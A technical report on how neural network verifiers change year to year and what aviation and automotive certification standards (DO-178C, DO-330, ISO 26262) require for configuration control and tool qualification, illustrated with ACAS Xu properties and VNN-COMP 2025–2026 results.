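# Version changes and configuration control of neural network verifiers over a certified product's life

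## What a neural network verifier does and why certification cares which version was used

A neural network verifier is a program that takes a neural network and a property and tries either to prove that the property holds for every input in a given region or to find an input that violates it. Engineers use verifiers because testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try, and infinitely many others lie between any two of them. Regulators have begun to ask for more than good test results. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the FAA, its US counterpart, have issued initial guidance on AI-based systems. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), this guidance emphasises verification against a formal specification and evidence of stable behaviour across the whole range of operating conditions.

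The strongest verifiers are research software, and their developers change them every year. Aircraft and cars stay in service for much longer than a year, so a proof from one version of a verifier may have to remain valid and repeatable long after everyone else has stopped using that version.

### One question about a collision-avoidance network

*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) calls ACAS Xu the oldest benchmark in the field. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises which way to turn. Its designers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified avionics hardware. They then explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network reads five numbers: the distance and angle to the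 other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It then scores five possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system chooses the one with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, pointed out that no number of simulations can rule out a bad advisory somewhere between the simulated points, and they built a verifier to settle such questions. One of their questions, property 3, concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Its input region is a box, meaning a range for each input:

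- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- intruder's heading at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly head-on
- own speed at least 980 feet per second
- intruder's speed at least 960 feet per second

At those speeds the two aircraft are less than a second apart. "Clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score.

In symbols, write P(x) for "x lies in the box", f for the network and Q for the condition on its output. The verifier has to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every x. In practice it looks for the opposite, an x that satisfies P and makes Q false. If no such x exists, the property holds. (This is why research papers report a successful proof as "UNSAT": the search for a violation has no solution.)

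A verifier answers each question with one of three verdicts, and Katz and colleagues got all three: the property holds; the property is violated, and the verifier supplies an input that breaks it, called a counterexample; or the result is inconclusive, usually because time ran out.

| Property | Networks | Holds | Violated | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, slow intruder, the "clear of conflict" score is at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
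| 2: for a distant, slow intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| 3: for a close, head-on intruder, "clear of conflict" is never the best advisory | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 7: with large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 42 proofs of property 3 took just under eight hours of computing in total, and the 41 proofs of property 1 took more than four and a half days. The 35 violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. A verdict of "violated" means that the network breaks the property as written, and an engineer still has to judge whether the aircraft is less safe.

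### Which parts of a verifier carry the proof

The main error to guard against is a false proof, which is a verdict of "holds" for a property that is violated. A verifier is sound if it never gives a false proof. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches "holds" or "violated". *FAME* (2026) explains that a sound verifier is usually incomplete because it works with bounds that enclose the network's true values, and loose bounds can fail to prove a property that holds.

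Bound propagation computes those limits layer by layer, over the whole box at once. Consider a toy network with a single input x between −1 and 1 and output g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). ReLU, the building block of the ACAS Xu networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so g(x) is the absolute value of x and never exceeds 1. Suppose the property to verify is that g(x) stays below 1.5. The crudest kind of bound propagation passes ranges forward through the network. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This upper bound of 2 is correct, but it is above 1.5, so the verdict is inconclusive.

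Branch and bound can prove more by splitting the problem into smaller cases. When x is between 0 and 1, the second ReLU stays at zero, so the sum cannot exceed 1. By symmetry, the same limit applies when x is between −1 and 0. These two cases cover the whole range, so the sum always stays below 1.5 and the property holds.

A better bounding method can prove the same property on the same network without any cutting. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the verifier α,β-CROWN bounds each ReLU between two straight lines. If the ReLU's input v can run from a negative number l to a positive number u, the upper line is u(v − l)/(u − l), and the lower line is αv for any α between 0 and 1. In the toy network the two upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (−x + 1)/2. Their sum is exactly 1 because x cancels, and this upper bound proves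 the property that the weaker bounds left inconclusive.

If a programmer drops the constant from the upper line, leaving v/2, the two lines add up to zero, and the verifier wrongly reports a proof that g never exceeds 0, although g(1) is 1. The program does not crash, and the change may even look like an improvement, since tighter bounds settle more questions in less time. The theorem that Li and colleagues cite for their method guarantees a valid bound only if the lines for each operation are valid.

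Other parts of a verifier, called heuristics, decide only how the search proceeds. Li and colleagues give two common rules for choosing where to cut a box: cut the longest side, or cut the side for which the width times the steepness of the current bound is largest. Either rule is safe, because the two halves cover the box whichever side the program cuts. A poor choice slows the search, and because every run has a time limit, this can turn a "holds" result into an inconclusive one. The choice of α is also a heuristic, as every value between 0 and 1 gives a valid line. But the proof depends on the code that keeps α inside that range, because with α at 1.2 the "lower" line would rise above the ReLU.

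The proof therefore depends on the code that reads the network and the property, the bounding lines, the arithmetic, and the bookkeeping that ensures no piece of the box is missed. A mistake in any of these can produce a false proof, whereas a mistake in a pure heuristic should at worst slow the run, provided that the programmers kept the heuristics separate from the parts the proof depends on. Confirming that separation requires reading the code.

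A verifier can give wrong answers even if the method it implements has been proven correct. Katz and colleagues proved their procedure sound and complete in exact arithmetic. Their program used floating-point numbers, which computers round at every step, because exact arithmetic is typically at least ten times slower. To limit the resulting error, the program measured the accumulated rounding error after every 5,000 steps of one kind and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. They wrote that this increases confidence but does not guarantee soundness. Both numbers are program settings that the next release can change.

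### From a verdict to certification evidence

A company seeking approval for an aircraft system has to show evidence. EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* (2017) accepts DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, as a means of compliance, and sets out its objectives, the activities that meet them, and the records showing that the company met them. A verifier's verdict becomes certification evidence when the company relies on it for one of those objectives. For example, the verdict "Property 3 holds on all 42 networks" might replace a large set of simulated encounters.

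An assessor will then ask why the verifier's verdict should be believed. Anyone can check a "violated" verdict by running the counterexample through the network and looking at the output, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. A "holds" verdict can't be checked this way unless the verifier also writes a proof certificate, a tree that repeats every case split and gives a reason why each final case contains no violation. Without a certificate and an independent program to check it, the company has to trust the verifier.

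Aviation rules address that trust through tool qualification, the documented case that people can rely on a tool for a stated use without checking its output by other means. Under DO-178C, a company must qualify a tool that replaces, reduces or automates a required activity if nobody verifies the tool's output. The detailed rules for tools are in a companion document, DO-330. ISO 26262 covers road vehicles.

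Qualification applies to one identified version of the tool, in one identified environment, for one stated use. The version matters because verifiers can have bugs that affect their verdicts. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) reports a bug in how an open-source verifier handles "or" conditions, which are common. For example, when the network is supposed to advise "strong right", a counterexample exists if any of the other four advisories scores lower. The verifier may answer "holds" only after ruling out all four cases. If it cannot settle one of them and finds no violation in the rest, it should answer "inconclusive". The developers quickly approved the paper's proposed fix, which enforces this rule. The versions before and after the fix have the same name but can give different verdicts on the same question.

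The bug also shows why the stated use matters. A company could have tested that verifier thoroughly on properties without "or" conditions and learned nothing about the faulty routine.

The environment matters because rounding can affect even counterexamples, which are supposed to be the easy case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers of this annual competition for verifiers re-ran every submitted counterexample with one fixed version of the software that executes the network. They concede that an input extremely close to the boundary may count as a violation in one setup and not in another. Fixing the versions makes the answer repeatable, but it cannot show which setup is right.

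By the same logic, EASA's guidance requires the company to carry out a change impact analysis if the tool or its operational environment (the hardware, operating system, libraries and settings it runs with) changes. The company must examine and document what the change can affect and which evidence it must redo.

All of this depends on the company knowing exactly what it ran, and configuration management keeps that record. A configuration item is anything that a project places under this control. NASA's handbook definition covers hardware, software or a combination, treated as a single entity. For a verifier such as α,β-CROWN, the items would include the commit (one recorded state of the source code, identified by a hash), the settings file, the PyTorch and CUDA libraries that do the arithmetic on the graphics processor, the driver, the processor itself and, for some problems, the commercial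 solver Gurobi. They would also include the network file and the property file. Cordeiro and colleagues note that a verifier examines a translation of the trained network into a common file format, so a change in the translator can change what is being verified.

A baseline is an approved, recorded set of such items, which people may change only through a controlled process. A NASA guidebook describes it as the configuration of the software at a discrete point in time. A problem report records a defect or an unexpected result and stays open until somebody resolves it. The developers of the verifier with the "or" bug were finished with the matter when they approved the fix, but a company with a certified product would still have to find out which old verdicts came from a commit with the bug and whether any of the properties checked contained an "or".

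### How long the evidence has to last

Researchers benefit from changing their tools. VNN-COMP gives points for each question a verifier settles correctly within the time limit and none for an inconclusive result, so a team that doesn't change its code can expect others to overtake it. The survey *ESBMC* (2026) covers a verifier for ordinary software, which faces the same difficulty. It calls the tension between changing the tool and complying with DO-330 acute, because each release that changes the tool's capabilities may require a new qualification. It says the products concerned last for decades.

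EASA's 2017 guidance contains procedures for modifying software that the agency had approved under the first edition of DO-178, from January 1982, and under the editions of 1985 and 1992. EASA evidently expected companies to be changing software whose approval rested on a standard up to 35 years old. A company may keep using the old edition for such changes only if, among other conditions, it has maintained and can still use the original plans, processes and life cycle environment, which includes the tools. If it has let that environment decay, it has to bring its processes and tool qualification up to the current edition before making the change.

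Cars have somewhat shorter lives. The average light vehicle on US roads was 12.8 years old in 2025, according to S&P Global Mobility's *U.S. Vehicle Age Rises Again to 12.8 Years in 2025* (2025), and the Korean-language Herald Economy (2026) reported in September that the average had reached 13 years for the first time. Passenger cars alone averaged 14.5 years in the Department of Transportation figures in SlashGear's *The Average Lifespan Of Automobiles On The Road Is Increasing*. In the European Union, the average in 2023 ranged from 8 years in Luxembourg to 17.5 in Greece, according to FuelsEurope's *Statistical Report 2026* (2026). Trucks there average 14 years, according to manufacturers' data reported in Origo's *Brüsszel terve befuccsolt* (2026).

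These are the ages of vehicles still in use, so they understate how long a vehicle lasts. S&P Global Mobility also reports that owners scrap a steady 4.5 percent of US vehicles each year. If that rate applied equally to vehicles of every age, the average life would be about 22 years. A manufacturer's promise to support a model is a separate commitment and may be much shorter, but safety questions about the model can come up for as long as people drive the last cars built. Katz and colleagues published their verifier in 2017 and VNN-COMP began in 2020, so the average car on American roads is older than both.

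## How often research verifiers change, and what drives the changes

Most of the leading verifiers change at least once a year, because their developers prepare them for VNN-COMP every summer. The competition's reports are the best public record of those changes. For nearly every tool, they list the team, the hardware, the repository (the online store of source code and its history) and the exact commit. The record has gaps because participation is voluntary. Cordeiro and colleagues put the number of verifiers at more than a dozen in January 2025, but only seven tools finished that summer's competition.

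### The competition year

Wooding (2026), in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*, announced these dates for 2026:

- April 2: kickoff meeting on the rules
- May 1: organisers finalise the rules
- May 8: last day to submit new benchmarks
- May 29: participants vote on which benchmarks to use
- June 30: participants finalise their tools' scripts and the organisers start running the tools
- July 24–25: organisers present the results at a symposium in Lisbon

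The schedule slipped a little. Ladner and colleagues report that benchmark discussion continued into June and that all teams had submitted their tools by mid-July, about ten days before the results.

A benchmark is a set of related questions, each with its own network, property and time limit. The rules cap the sum of a benchmark's time limits at six hours. The ACAS Xu benchmark has 186 questions, which leaves 116 seconds for each. Katz and colleagues' verifier took more than two and a half hours on average to prove property 1, so a verifier has to be far faster to score well today.

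The version recorded in the competition report includes changes made in the last days before the deadline, along with any mistakes in them. Agate, a new verifier by David Shriver, entered the 2026 competition with a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid, and it scored zero. Shriver has since fixed it, but a company that adopted the commit listed in the report would still get the bug.

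### What the scoring rewards

VNN-COMP awards 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated" verdict and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that the organisers dropped the bonus for fast answers that year, so speed now matters only for meeting the time limits.

The penalty is mild by certification standards. Suppose a verifier cannot finish a proof, and the property holds with probability p. Reporting "holds" anyway earns 10p − 150(1 − p) points on average, which is more than the zero points for an inconclusive result whenever p is above 15/16, or about 94 percent. A team that cared only about its score would therefore take a 6 percent risk of a false proof, which is higher than any assessor would accept.

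In practice, even more wrong answers could go unpenalised, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, every "holds" answer earns 10 points. *SoundnessBench* (2024) describes how Marabou, one of the better-known verifiers, reported proofs for every question in a 2023 competition benchmark of vision transformers (a type of image-recognition network). No participant found a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver that Marabou used. Marabou appears in neither the 2025 nor the 2026 ranking, although one of its team's benchmarks is still in use.

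Another competitor, Sarthak Das's SobolBox, evaluates a network at many points, searches around the most extreme outputs it finds, and treats those extremes as the network's limits, though the true limits may lie further out. Das describes the resulting "holds" verdicts as high-confidence but unsound, yet the 2026 results count 204 of them as verified. A "holds" verdict from a ranked tool is therefore not necessarily a proof.

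Competition teams get no points for keeping their settings files compatible with last year's, or for checking that a new version gives the same answers as the old one on problems the old one had solved, although a company with a certified product needs both.

### The tools of 2025, one year later

Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven ranked tools. In 2026, eleven teams entered thirteen tools, with Vanderbilt and Stony Brook universities entering two each. All seven tools from 2025 returned. The six new ones were ACT, Agate, Bright, n2v, SuperSimple and vibecheck.

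| Tool | Place in 2025 | Place in 2026 | Repository | Commit | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 | New one for each competition | None listed in either year | Same (GPU) |
| NeuralSAT | 2 | 4 | Same | Same | Same (GPU) |
| PyRAT | 3 | 3 | Same | Changed | Changed from CPU only to GPU |
| CORA | 4 | 6 | Moved | Changed | Same (GPU) |
| NNV | 5 | 5 | Same | Changed | Same (GPU) |
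| nnenum | 6 | 11 | Moved | Changed | Same (CPU only) |
| SobolBox | 7 | 12 | Moved | Changed | Same (CPU only) |

(A CPU is a computer's general-purpose processor. A GPU, or graphics processor, does many simple calculations at once.)

CORA and nnenum each moved from one team member's personal GitHub account to another's, and SobolBox moved from GitHub to Codeberg, another code-hosting site. Anyone who recorded only the web address in 2025 now has a link to a location the team no longer uses for its competition code, and the owner of a personal account is not obliged to keep the old code online.

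In 2025 PyRAT's developers described the tool as sound in floating-point arithmetic, meaning that its bounds remain valid despite rounding. In 2026 they limited that description to runs on the CPU and moved their competition entry to a machine with a GPU. A company that copied the 2026 setup could not simply cite the 2025 description. It also could not easily check the code, because CEA, the French research organisation behind PyRAT, licenses the tool as closed source.

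The α,β-CROWN team publishes a separate repository for each competition, with a note telling users to use it only to reproduce the competition results and to use the main version for anything else. Neither report lists a commit for either version. A company that wants to cite α,β-CROWN's first place in its safety evidence would have to work out how the version it runs differs from the one that won.

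### New algorithms and tuned settings

Some updates add a new proof method. For 2025, the α,β-CROWN team added Clip-and-Verify, which uses linear constraints to clip the input region (Zhou, Chavez et al., *Clip-and-Verify*).

Suppose a network has one input, x, and the verifier has to show that the output stays above zero for every x between −1 and 1. Bound propagation has established that the output is at least x + 0.5. This bound is above zero wherever x is greater than −0.5, so that part of the range needs no more work. Ordinary branch and bound would cut the range in half and compute new bounds for both halves. Clipping instead keeps only the stretch from −1 to −0.5, a quarter of the original range. The team reported that the method cut both the problem size and the total running time by more than half on one family of problems, which involve checking whether a neural network keeps the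 system it controls stable.

Clipping speeds up the search, but it is not a heuristic, because a bug in it could make the verifier give a false proof. If the program cut at −0.6 instead of −0.5, for example, it would discard the inputs between those values without having settled them. An assessor therefore has to treat this update as a change to the part of the verifier that determines whether its proofs are correct.

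The nnenum team made smaller changes for 2026. It reduced the memory its tool needs for convolution layers, which are common in image networks, and added some support for networks with connections that skip layers.

Teams also tune their settings for each benchmark before the organisers publish the final questions. *β-CROWN*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, includes instructions for an early version of the α,β-CROWN method that name a different settings file for almost every network tested. The NNV team also chooses its method according to the benchmark. One of its methods handles large networks better but gives only probabilistic guarantees, so a change of settings can alter what "holds" means.

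A company with its own network has no tuned settings to start from, so it may get much weaker results than the ranking suggests. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future competitions.

### Students and successors

University groups develop most of these tools, and students do much of the work. In 2025 the nnenum team consisted of a student, Ali Arjomandbigdeli, and his supervisor, Stanley Bak. In 2026 Bak was working with Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson, and the code had moved to Wehbe's account. The α,β-CROWN team kept its two leaders, but only one of its six other members from 2025 returned in 2026. Four more helped develop the verifier that year but did not work on the competition benchmarks.

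This turnover is normal for a university but awkward for a company that may need someone to explain a particular commit ten years later, when the person who wrote it will probably have a different job.

Sometimes a group replaces the tool altogether. NNV runs in MATLAB, a commercial computing environment. Its developers at Vanderbilt have now written a successor in Python, n2v, because most machine-learning researchers work in Python with PyTorch. They entered both tools in 2026:

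| | "Holds" | "Violated" | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNV | 1,028 | 963 | 1,991 |
| n2v | 632 | 1,045 | 1,677 |

n2v, the successor to NNV, found more violations but far fewer proofs. It was not yet a replacement for NNV for users who need "holds" verdicts, even though both tools come from the same group and share many methods. A company also couldn't transfer its qualification evidence from NNV to n2v, because n2v is a new implementation.

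### A new format for properties

The format of the file that states the property has also changed. Since the second competition, in 2021, tools have read properties in a format called VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser (the code that reads and interprets the file). Every team had to write its own, and according to Ladner and colleagues, the tools differed subtly in what they accepted. If a parser misreads a property, the verifier can produce a valid proof of the wrong statement.

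Version 1.0 also couldn't express some useful properties. Arjomandbigdeli and Bak wanted to check that the output of a network that steers an aircraft along a taxiway stays close to a simple formula in its inputs, but VNN-LIB could not relate outputs to inputs in this way. They instead added a connection that copies the inputs to the output side of the network, followed by a layer that calculates the formula. The verifier therefore examined a modified network, and someone has to argue that a proof about it also applies to the original.

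VNN-LIB 2.0 came out in 2026. It has a formal grammar, and its developers supplied parsers in several programming languages. It can describe properties that involve several networks or several runs of the same network. All 24 benchmarks in the competition's main track came in both versions of the format, and four of the six in the "extended" track came only in 2.0. When a tool couldn't read part of a 2.0 file, it used the 1.0 file instead.

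Verifiers still differ in their support for the new format. PyRAT's developers have added support for it, SobolBox still reads the old format, and the version of Agate in the competition could not handle strict inequalities ("less than" rather than "at most").

The organisers aim to move fully to 2.0 in 2027. Developers may then have little reason to maintain their 1.0 parsers. A company that updates its verifier after that may have to translate its old property files and show that each translation means the same as the original. If it stays with its old verifier, it can keep its old files, but it can't run that verifier on benchmarks published only in 2.0.

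### Libraries that change underneath

A verifier can also stop working because something it depends on has changed. Wang and colleagues published their method in 2021, and their instructions require Python 3.7 or later and PyTorch 1.8. α,β-CROWN gets its bounds from a library called auto_LiRPA. An older copy of that library's instructions required Python 3.7 or later and PyTorch 1.11 or later, while the current documentation requires at least Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0. A computer set up with Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.8 therefore cannot run the current library until someone upgrades both, and the upgrade replaces the code that does the arithmetic.

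The 2021 instructions for reproducing the paper's results also don't specify which commit of α,β-CROWN to download from its repository. Anyone who follows them today gets the current version.

People can also install an old version by accident. Python users often install libraries from PyPI, a public index, where the last release of auto_LiRPA was version 0.3 on September 21, 2022 (PyPI, 2022; DepScope, *auto-lirpa*). The repository has changed since then, including in March 2025, two and a half years later (Ecosyste.ms, *auto_LiRPA*). According to the library's documentation, users should install it from the repository. Two engineers who both write "auto_LiRPA" in their records may therefore have used code written years apart.

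MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to run the verifier from MATLAB, a commercial product, through an add-on that the company introduced with release R2026a. A MATLAB release is easier to cite than a commit, but its number doesn't by itself identify the version of α,β-CROWN that the add-on calls.

### vibecheck, a verifier written by a coding agent

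Bak and Wehbe created vibecheck, the newcomer that did best in 2026, in about two months. They used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly with the model Opus 4.8. They call the tool "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI system writes from a person's instructions.

It came second in both tracks. In the main track it scored 2,278.6 of a possible 2,400 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 2,344.0 and ahead of third-placed PyRAT with 1,813.6. It settled 3,108 of the 3,373 questions, 56 fewer than α,β-CROWN, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it. nnenum, which Bak published in 2021, finished eleventh with 489.3 points, but it ran without a GPU.

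Most of vibecheck's methods come from earlier research. It combines bound propagation with zonotopes and star sets, two other ways of enclosing the values a network can produce. It adjusts the slopes of its ReLU bounds in the style of α,β-CROWN and uses Gurobi for some problems. Bak and Wehbe describe its GPU-based branch-and-bound solver as "maybe new". The agent could draw on a large published literature and test each version on thousands of questions from the competition.

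Bak is also a general chair of the competition, according to the VNN-COMP website. Several other organisers work on competing tools too. The organisers ran every entry themselves and published the results. The report gives vibecheck's repository and commit, so others can repeat the runs.

Using a coding agent doesn't make version control harder, because a commit identifies the code exactly, whoever or whatever wrote it, and nobody needs to rerun the agent to get the same verifier. Review is harder, because an assessor will want to know who has read the parts of the code that the proof depends on. A clean competition record is no substitute for that review, since the organisers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample, as the Marabou case showed.

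vibecheck also suggests that verifiers will change faster. α,β-CROWN grew out of a long series of research papers, and a group of two nearly matched it in a couple of months. If other teams work in the same way, a company could see a complete rewrite of its verifier between one summer and the next, where it used to see a new feature or two.

### Why one year's results don't compare with the next

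A company deciding whether to update can't use the rankings to work out how much better this year's version is. The organisers scale the scores so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, which means a tool loses points when a rival improves, even if the tool itself has not changed. NeuralSAT fell from second place to fourth with the same commit listed in both years.

The benchmarks change as well. The main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 to 24 in 2026. Seven of the eight additions moved up from the 2025 extended track because at least half of the participants voted for them. A benchmark can also change while keeping its name. NN4Sys, which covers databases and video streaming, had twelve networks in 2025 and eleven in 2026. The organisers also tightened their check on counterexamples in 2026.

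Some of the questions are too easy to show much progress. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered a deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple to find out how many. It looks for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries bound propagation without splitting the question into cases, and gives up if neither works. SuperSimple settled 1,551 questions, 46 percent of the main track.

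Ladner and colleagues would like future competitions to include scored benchmarks designed to track progress from year to year. Until those exist, a company has to compare verifier versions itself by running the old and new ones on the same questions and the same machine. The organisers have made this easier by publishing each year's benchmarks and, since 2026, the software that runs the competition, which anyone can install on their own server.

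## What aviation, automotive and functional safety standards require of tool versions

If a company keeps an old version of a verifier or adopts a new one, what its assessor will expect depends on the product. Aircraft software comes under DO-178C and DO-330, and the electronics in road vehicles come under ISO 26262. ISO 26262 is one of many industry adaptations of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. These standards were written with ordinary tools in mind, such as compilers and test programs, so a company has to work out for itself how the rules apply to a neural network verifier.

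These standards require work from a company when it runs a new version of a verifier, moves its current version to a different computer, uses it for a different purpose or learns of a defect in it. A new release of a verifier such as α,β-CROWN doesn't by itself create any work, because the company's baseline still contains the commit it chose.

### DO-178C: tools that a company can find again

RTCA, the US body that publishes DO-178C, sells the text. An unofficial copy of the configuration management chapter, *7.0 软件配置管理流程 SOFTWARE CONFIGURATION MANAGEMENT PROCESS*, is online in Chinese and English. Its section numbers and titles match those in the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), but a company should quote the standard from a purchased copy.

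One of the chapter's objectives (7.1.i) is that the tools used to produce the software are "identified, controlled, and retrievable". Section 7.5 extends identification to the tools a company uses to develop, control, build, verify or load its software, so it covers a verifier. The company lists these tools in the Software Life Cycle Environment Configuration Index. The objectives are the same for all software levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to D.

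Identification requires a new identifier whenever a configuration item changes. A commit hash meets this rule automatically because any edit to the code produces a different hash, but the name "α,β-CROWN" does not because it covers every version. A settings file kept outside the repository needs its own identifier.

Control means that nobody may alter an established baseline. The company can create a new baseline from the old one if it records, approves and tracks the changes. To get credit for work done under the old baseline, it must be able to trace the new baseline back to the old one.

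To make a tool retrievable, the company needs an approved source, such as its own archive, and procedures that prevent unauthorised changes. A link to a research group's repository is a poor substitute because repositories can move, as those of CORA, nnenum and SobolBox did.

How strictly the company must do all this depends on the control category. Control Category 2, the less strict, includes identification, retrieval, protection against unauthorised changes and data retention. Control Category 1 adds formal baselines, problem reports, change reviews and duplicate copies in physically separate archives. The guidance on tool qualification determines which category applies to a qualified tool.

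These duties continue after the authority approves the product because, according to the bilingual copy, configuration management lasts throughout the service life of the system or equipment. For an aircraft, somebody must therefore be able to retrieve the verifier decades after its developers stopped working on it.

### How the qualification level changes the work

Being able to find a verifier again doesn't show that its verdicts are right. That is the purpose of tool qualification, and DO-330 has five levels of it, from TQL-1 (the most demanding) to TQL-5. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains how a company finds the level it needs. Tools that could put an error into the airborne software, such as code generators, need TQL-1 to TQL-4. A verifier only reads the network, so the worst it can do is miss an error. Its level depends on the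 software level and on what the company wants to skip because of its verdicts:

| What the company uses the verdict for | Software level A or B | Software level C or D |
|---|---|---|
| Only the objectives that apply to the network file the verifier examined | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Also to justify dropping or reducing other verification | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a company uses a verifier to prove property 3 on the ACAS Xu network files. If it uses the proof only to show that those networks meet their requirement, TQL-5 is enough for the verifier at any software level. If the software is at level A or B and the company also uses the proof to skip some tests of the compiled networks on the aircraft's computer, the verifier needs TQL-4. DO-178C deliberately requires several kinds of checks on software, and skipping those tests would remove one of them.

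At TQL-5 the company can do nearly everything itself, without any data from the developers. It writes Tool Operational Requirements, which state what it needs the tool to do. For example, given a ReLU network and a box of inputs, the verifier must report "holds" only if the property holds. The requirements can omit functions the company does not use. The company then installs the verifier in its operational environment, tests it there against the requirements, and checks that the requirements are complete enough to justify the credit it claims. It also has to analyse the tool's known problems, which for a research verifier probably means reading the issue list in its repository.

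PyRAT's closed source code is therefore no formal obstacle at TQL-5. But this level relies on testing, and a verifier can pass every qualification test and still give a false proof for an untested kind of question, as the "or" bug showed. An assessor who knows this may well ask for more than the minimum.

TQL-4 requires documents that a research team is unlikely to have written. These documents must describe everything the tool does and give some detail about its architecture, and somebody must verify that the tool does what they describe. If the developers add support for a new type of layer before the summer competition, the documents must describe that too, even if the company never uses it. A company that can't get these documents may write the missing ones itself, or it can qualify the verifier at TQL-5 and give up the extra credit.

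At TQL-4, the tools that developers used to build and check the verifier may also need qualification. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Qualification of Tools Used to Develop or Verify a Software Tool* (2017), a paper from an industry user group, quotes the DO-330 rule that a tool needs the same qualification level as the verifier if it can introduce an error into the verifier, and TQL-5 if it can only miss an error, unless somebody verifies its output. This rule does not apply to a verifier at TQL-5.

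Bak and Wehbe built the verifier vibecheck with a coding agent, which can introduce errors. Under this rule, a company using vibecheck at TQL-4 would have to qualify the agent or, more realistically, have people verify the code as DO-330 specifies, but at TQL-5 it would not have to account for the agent.

### DO-330's rules for a previously qualified tool

Section 11.2 of DO-330 covers tools that a company has already qualified. Reusing one takes the least work when nothing has changed. According to Pothon, this means that the tool's version, operational requirements and data, and environments are the same, and the required qualification level is no higher than before. A verifier qualified at TQL-4 can therefore serve a project that needs TQL-5, but not the other way round.

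NeuralSAT's developers entered the same commit in the 2025 and 2026 competitions. A company that had qualified that commit in 2025 could have reused it on a new project in 2026 if its computers and settings had stayed the same. The company would still have had to declare the tool in the new project's Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, because a qualification applies only to the system named in that plan.

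If only the operational environment changes, for example because the company replaces its workstations, DO-330 limits the required impact analysis to two tasks. The company must show that the environment in which the tool was tested is representative of the new one, and examine which parts of its own operational verification and validation the change affects. It can do both without the tool's developers. Pothon thinks this is probably the most important part of the guidance on previously qualified tools.

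If the tool itself changes, the company's impact analysis must identify what to verify again. DO-330 sets no fixed list, so the work depends on the change and the qualification level. At TQL-5 the company reconsiders its operational requirements and repeats the affected tests. At TQL-4 it also needs up-to-date documents on the tool's functions and evidence that the new version matches them.

EASA's guidance on changes to airborne software lists introducing a new tool version, or changing how a company uses a tool, among the changes to analyse. The company has to describe the impact and identify the activities that will keep the software compliant. Updating the verifier can therefore mean reviewing not only the tool but also the evidence for the product.

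### Whether PyTorch is part of the verifier or its environment

For a typical desktop program, replacing the workstation changes the environment, and installing a new release changes the tool. This distinction is harder to apply to a neural network verifier because much of its arithmetic takes place in libraries that its developers did not write.

In α,β-CROWN, for example, PyTorch and CUDA multiply the numbers that make up the bounding lines. If a new version of either library rounds differently, the bounds can change even though the verifier's commit has not. A company can use the shorter analysis if it counts PyTorch as part of the environment, but if it counts PyTorch as part of the tool, it has to identify every verifier function that depends on PyTorch, which is nearly all of them.

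DO-330 classes code like PyTorch as external components. Pothon gives file management routines and memory allocation calls as examples. Only TQL-1 and TQL-2 require a check that developers have identified these components correctly, and only TQL-1 requires testing each of the components' functions. At the levels a verifier needs, DO-330 therefore doesn't require anyone to examine PyTorch separately.

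It is safer to treat any library that computes bounds as part of the tool, and to keep the environment category for things like the screen, the file system and the network connection. The graphics processor and its driver belong with the libraries, because they can also affect rounding. The company should decide this in its original qualification plan, because if it waits until the first update, it will be tempted to choose whichever answer means less work.

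### Qualifications that predate DO-330

DO-330 appeared in December 2011, and many aircraft still fly with software approved under earlier editions of DO-178. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) and EASA's guidance of the same year have almost identical rules for the tools behind that software:

| Original approval | Does the company want to declare the software equivalent to DO-178C? | Rule for tools |
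|---|---|---|
| DO-178 or DO-178A | It may not | For a new or modified tool, use DO-178C to decide whether it needs qualification, and DO-330 to qualify it |
| DO-178B | No | For a new or modified tool, use either the company's existing DO-178B process or DO-330 |
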